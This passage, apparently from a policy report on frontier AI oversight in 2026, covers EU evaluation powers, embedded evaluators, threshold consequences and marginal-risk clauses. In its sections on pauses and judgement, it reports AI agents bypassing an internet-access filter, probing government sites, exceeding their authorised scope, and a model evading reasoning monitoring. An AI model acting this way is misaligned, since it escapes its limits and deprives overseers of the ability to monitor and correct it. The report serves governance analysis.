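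Illinois's SB 315 goes further than a registry by making large developers pay for outside audits. But those developers write their own safety frameworks and thresholds, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its framework without showing that the thresholds were any good. California had not settled what an adequate audit is either. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to set audit standards and whether to require evaluators inside the companies.

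Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan argued that strong legal requirements prevent tests done for show. Both can be right, because a law can force a company to run a test without making it do more with the results than the law demands.

State institutes don't depend on developers for income, but they may depend on them for access to their models. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, even though the institute had tested an earlier Mythos model in detail.

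The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, gives the Commission a legal right to demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it. The Commission can inspect and change the model's internal state during a test, and its access can match or exceed that of any of the provider's employees. It can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do, so that the provider cannot learn the test questions from the logs and train a later model on them.

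The Commission may appoint outside experts to do this work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the provider or another provider in at least the previous twelve months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. This is probably reasonable, because a strict ban could exclude many of the people who know how to test these models.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that some concerned security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI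 and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The same newsletter describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who complained that the strictest duties still depend on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

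### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit "embedded evaluators". *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as people from other organisations who would each get a desk, a badge and a company laptop. They would have almost the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk staff and could publish their findings freely. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

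Embedded evaluators could see what an ordinary test of a finished model cannot show, such as how staff use unreleased models and which warnings managers overrule. They might also come to sympathise with the staff they work with. Because the pledges are voluntary, a company can end the evaluators' access.

Constantin argues that much of what Amodei proposed was already binding in the EU. Article 55 of the AI Act does require testing, risk mitigation, security and incident reporting, but it doesn't require providers to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The AI Office is still working out what this kind of embedded evaluation should involve, and will hold a workshop on it in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether evaluators should see training data, internal-only models and incident records, and on what grounds a provider may redact their reports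 or delay publication.

Redaction may matter as much as access, since Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative in the company's internal data. In its call, the Commission suggests that reports could state what the provider removed and whether the removal affects the conclusions. Readers would at least know how far to trust the published part.

### What has to happen after a crossing

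The consequences of crossing a threshold range from a letter to a regulator to a halt in development. These are examples of rules that require each:

| Consequence | Where it comes from | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Notify a regulator | AI Act, within two weeks | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute |
| Test further | AI Act, Article 55 | Classification as a model with systemic risk |
| Add safeguards | OpenAI's framework, before release | A High capability |
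| Justify in writing why the risk is acceptable | Code of Practice, for signatories | Classification as a model with systemic risk |
| Withhold release | Seoul commitments | Risk that safeguards cannot bring below the company's own threshold |
| Halt development | OpenAI's framework | A Critical capability, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

The written justification is close to a safety case, although the Code doesn't prescribe the form of the argument.

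Notification and testing are legal duties, and training a model with more than a set number of operations is usually enough to trigger them. Withholding a release and halting development, which cost companies the most, are mostly promises, and the company that made the promise decides when it applies.

The Commission can also keep a model off the market. The implementing act allows this as an urgent interim measure when there is a risk of serious harm, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists recalls among the Commission's powers. But the interim measure also requires a provisional finding that the provider has broken the AI Act. A dangerous capability is not enough by itself, so a provider that had followed every procedure might be hard to stop this way.

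### Written thresholds and separate judgements in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic changed what happens when a model crosses one of its thresholds. Under its earlier policy, the company promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in the new version, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready, whether Anthropic stops now depends partly on how far behind its rivals are, which has no bearing on how dangerous the model is. Anthropic's defenders can reply that if a careful company pauses alone, a less careful one takes the lead. That may be true, but the threshold no longer guarantees a pause when competitive pressure to continue is greatest.

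In April Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* reports that the company wanted to reduce misuse and give defenders time to adapt. Anthropic's policy apparently has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the decision to limit access seems to have been a separate judgement. The Code's guidance suggests staged access and vetted use as ways to reduce risk, but leaves the choice to the provider.

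OpenAI's handling of Astra is the clearest case of a written threshold leading a company to act. Because the model might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI paused some internal work in August. When it confirmed the rating in September, it restricted Astra's most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios. The framework required adequate safeguards, but OpenAI chose their form. It later put GPT-6.2 on general sale under the same rating.

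On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Axios linked the pauses to the break-in at Hugging Face. The possible Critical rating, announced eleven days earlier, may also have contributed.

A second pause followed in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead connects the pause to earlier incidents. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to something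 its agents had done, not to a test score above a threshold. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, a condition that nobody outside the company could check.

Also in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's framework has no capability level for a model that exceeds its instructions, so the company appears to have relied on judgement.

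These cases suggest that the written thresholds covered only part of the danger. They mostly describe what a model can help someone do, whereas several of the 2026 decisions were about what models did without permission. Judgement is valuable because nobody can list every danger in advance, but a company can also use it to continue. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor, released it anyway, and claimed that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests, and it released that model too. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but nobody could check them against its earlier statement, which included no measure or value.

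### Marginal-risk clauses

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer relax its safeguards, or continue when it would otherwise stop, because rivals' models already pose the same risk. OpenAI's framework has contained one since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's condition about its lead over competitors can similarly let it continue when it would otherwise pause.

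The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard achieves little if attackers can use another model. Suppose 100 attackers can use either of two equally capable models, and each developer's safeguards independently stop 95% of them. With both sets of safeguards in place, about ten attackers get help from at least one model. If the first developer drops its safeguards, all 100 get help. The second developer's safeguards then protect nobody, so dropping them adds no risk.

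But once both developers have dropped their safeguards, neither can undo the damage alone. If the first restores its safeguards, all 100 attackers can still use the second developer's model. Before the second dropped its safeguards, the first could have brought the number back down to ten by itself. Each developer can therefore be right that its own change made nothing worse, even though the two changes together can leave everyone less safe. The clause also gives developers a reason to exaggerate how dangerous their rivals' models are.

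The AI Office discussed the clauses with the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026. It said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. That summary describes a provider that advances its models' capabilities in response to competitors, while CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* refers more broadly to a provider that changes its safety approach. The difference matters because a company might keep all its safeguards and still use a rival's progress to justify training a more dangerous model.

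The AI Office published its own report of the meeting on 3 August. Digital Magazin, a German trade publication, summarises the Office's position more strictly, as requiring both evidence and a set procedure. It infers that a provider would have to document which rival model it was using for comparison and which checks it would still carry out. It adds that the Office had not yet presented a final method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe. A provider would struggle to establish this, since it can test a rival's public model but can't see the monitoring behind it. The Commission could demand that information from both companies, so it is better placed than either to judge the comparison.
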